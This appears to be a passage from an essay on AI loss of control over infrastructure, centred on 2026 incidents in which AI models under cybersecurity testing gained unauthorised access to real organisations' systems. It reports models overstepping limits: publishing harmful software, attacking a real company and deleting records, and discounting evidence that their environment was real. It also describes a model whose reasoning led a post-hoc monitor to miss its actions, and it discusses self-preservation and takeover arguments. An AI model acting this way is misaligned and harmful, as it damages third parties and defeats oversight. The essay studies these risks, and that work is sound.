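On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Meta and Google later confirmed similar cases, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

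In September Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers its three original cases and a fourth found in August. In each case, the company had told a model to retrieve secret information from a fictional target, and that it was in a simulation without internet access. A mistake in the setup had left the internet connected. The models also ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

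Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's and deleted records there. An internal research model stopped after identifying its environment as real. But when Anthropic reran that case from various points, the model usually continued, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

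Anthropic first attributed the incidents mostly to the faulty setup, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. It later decided that the models had also shown bias by discounting evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their task recklessly. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

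The models were carrying out the exercise they had been given, and they did not try to escape, coordinate with others or hide what they had done. Under the criteria of Stix and colleagues, the reported damage was small enough for these incidents to count as "deviations", which fall far below loss of control. The incidents still show that an AI with no hostile goals of its own can enter a system without permission if it has a task, the skill to carry it out and too little concern about the consequences.

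Anthropic's description covers systems that held accounts, software and data, and mentions no industrial control system. No control system is known to have been involved in Meta's or Google's cases either, but less information about them is available. The incidents are therefore evidence that models can get into ordinary IT systems, not that they can reach a pump or keep a process in a harmful state. In Monterrey, Claude tried to get from a utility's office network into its control systems but failed at a login.

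A break-in was also more likely than in ordinary use, because Anthropic had told the models to hack something and had removed their safeguards. But safeguards are not a complete answer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately connected it to the internet, so they could not have isolated it better without changing the test.

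The intrusions took a long time to notice. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. Its first search, of about 141,000 test records, had missed it. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. An infrastructure owner would have no such records of an AI run by someone else, and would have to find the intrusion from its own logs.

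Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring systems would have caught the incidents. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another set, which examines a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. This supports using checks that judge only the action, such as the software layer that Joo and Kim put in front of their air-handling plant, which rejected an off-limits setpoint whatever the agent's reason for choosing it.

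A developer's monitors protect others only from models that the developer runs, not from an open-weight model on a private computer or a stolen copy of a commercial one. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for stronger protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained model, to reduce the risk of theft. Sending data out of a plant's control network without giving the AI standing access to that network, as the nine agencies advise, protects against any model, whoever runs it.

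### Whether an AI would damage what it depends on

AI systems run on computers that need electricity, cooling and people to repair them, so an AI that wanted to keep running would seem to have a good reason to leave infrastructure alone. Vermeer's fourth requirement supports this, because an AI that depends on people would not survive destroying the society that maintains it.

This is a reasonable argument that an AI wouldn't deliberately cause widespread destruction, at least while it depends on human workers. It applies much less to smaller disasters. Data centres need their own power supply and equipment, but they don't need every town to have heating or clean water, and some have backup generators.

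The argument also depends on the AI considering its own survival. Nothing in the 2026 incidents suggests that the models considered what they needed to keep running. They caused damage because they pursued a narrow task and misread the evidence about where they were. An AI that malfunctions because of a software error could also send a harmful command, and it would do so even if the command shut down the computers it runs on.

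An AI with a strong interest in staying on might also want to control infrastructure without damaging it. The equipment would keep working, so people would have less reason to notice, and they might hesitate to cut off an AI that was running something they needed. But as long as AI needs power and data centres run by people, people can switch those off, though this would be very disruptive if other services relied on the same computers.

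It is uncertain how long this dependence will last. Capable robots could eventually do much of the repair work, but State Grid's planned inspection robots still need people to build, deploy and maintain them.

### Loss of control without access to infrastructure

People could also lose control of an AI that had no access to physical infrastructure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists deception, persuasion, evading oversight and self-copying among the abilities relevant to loss of control, and none of these requires access to operational technology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also raises the possibility that people might release a highly autonomous AI on purpose. Ten of the 12 concrete scenarios that Stix and colleagues found were in categories other than infrastructure disruption, such as economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

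Critics of RAND's work on extinction argue that people usually seize power by disabling enough of the opposition that the rest give up, rather than by killing everyone. They add that an AI that gained power this way could decide later what to do with it. If they are right, the physical systems an AI would need to cause extinction are a poor guide to what it would need to take control.

This objection shows that keeping AI out of control systems wouldn't prevent loss of control. Write access still matters because it affects how much harm follows and how well people can respond. A town whose waterworks runs on separate controls still has water while others deal with a rogue AI elsewhere. If the same AI also ran the waterworks, staff would have to take back the pumps while dealing with everything else.

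Infrastructure matters more directly if people give up control gradually. The International AI Safety Report calls this passive loss of control: people rely on AI so heavily for decisions or other important functions that they can no longer direct it in practice. This can happen without any AI deceiving or resisting anyone. A utility that follows the rules and keeps an off switch could still lose control this way if its experienced operators retired and no one learned to run the plant by hand.
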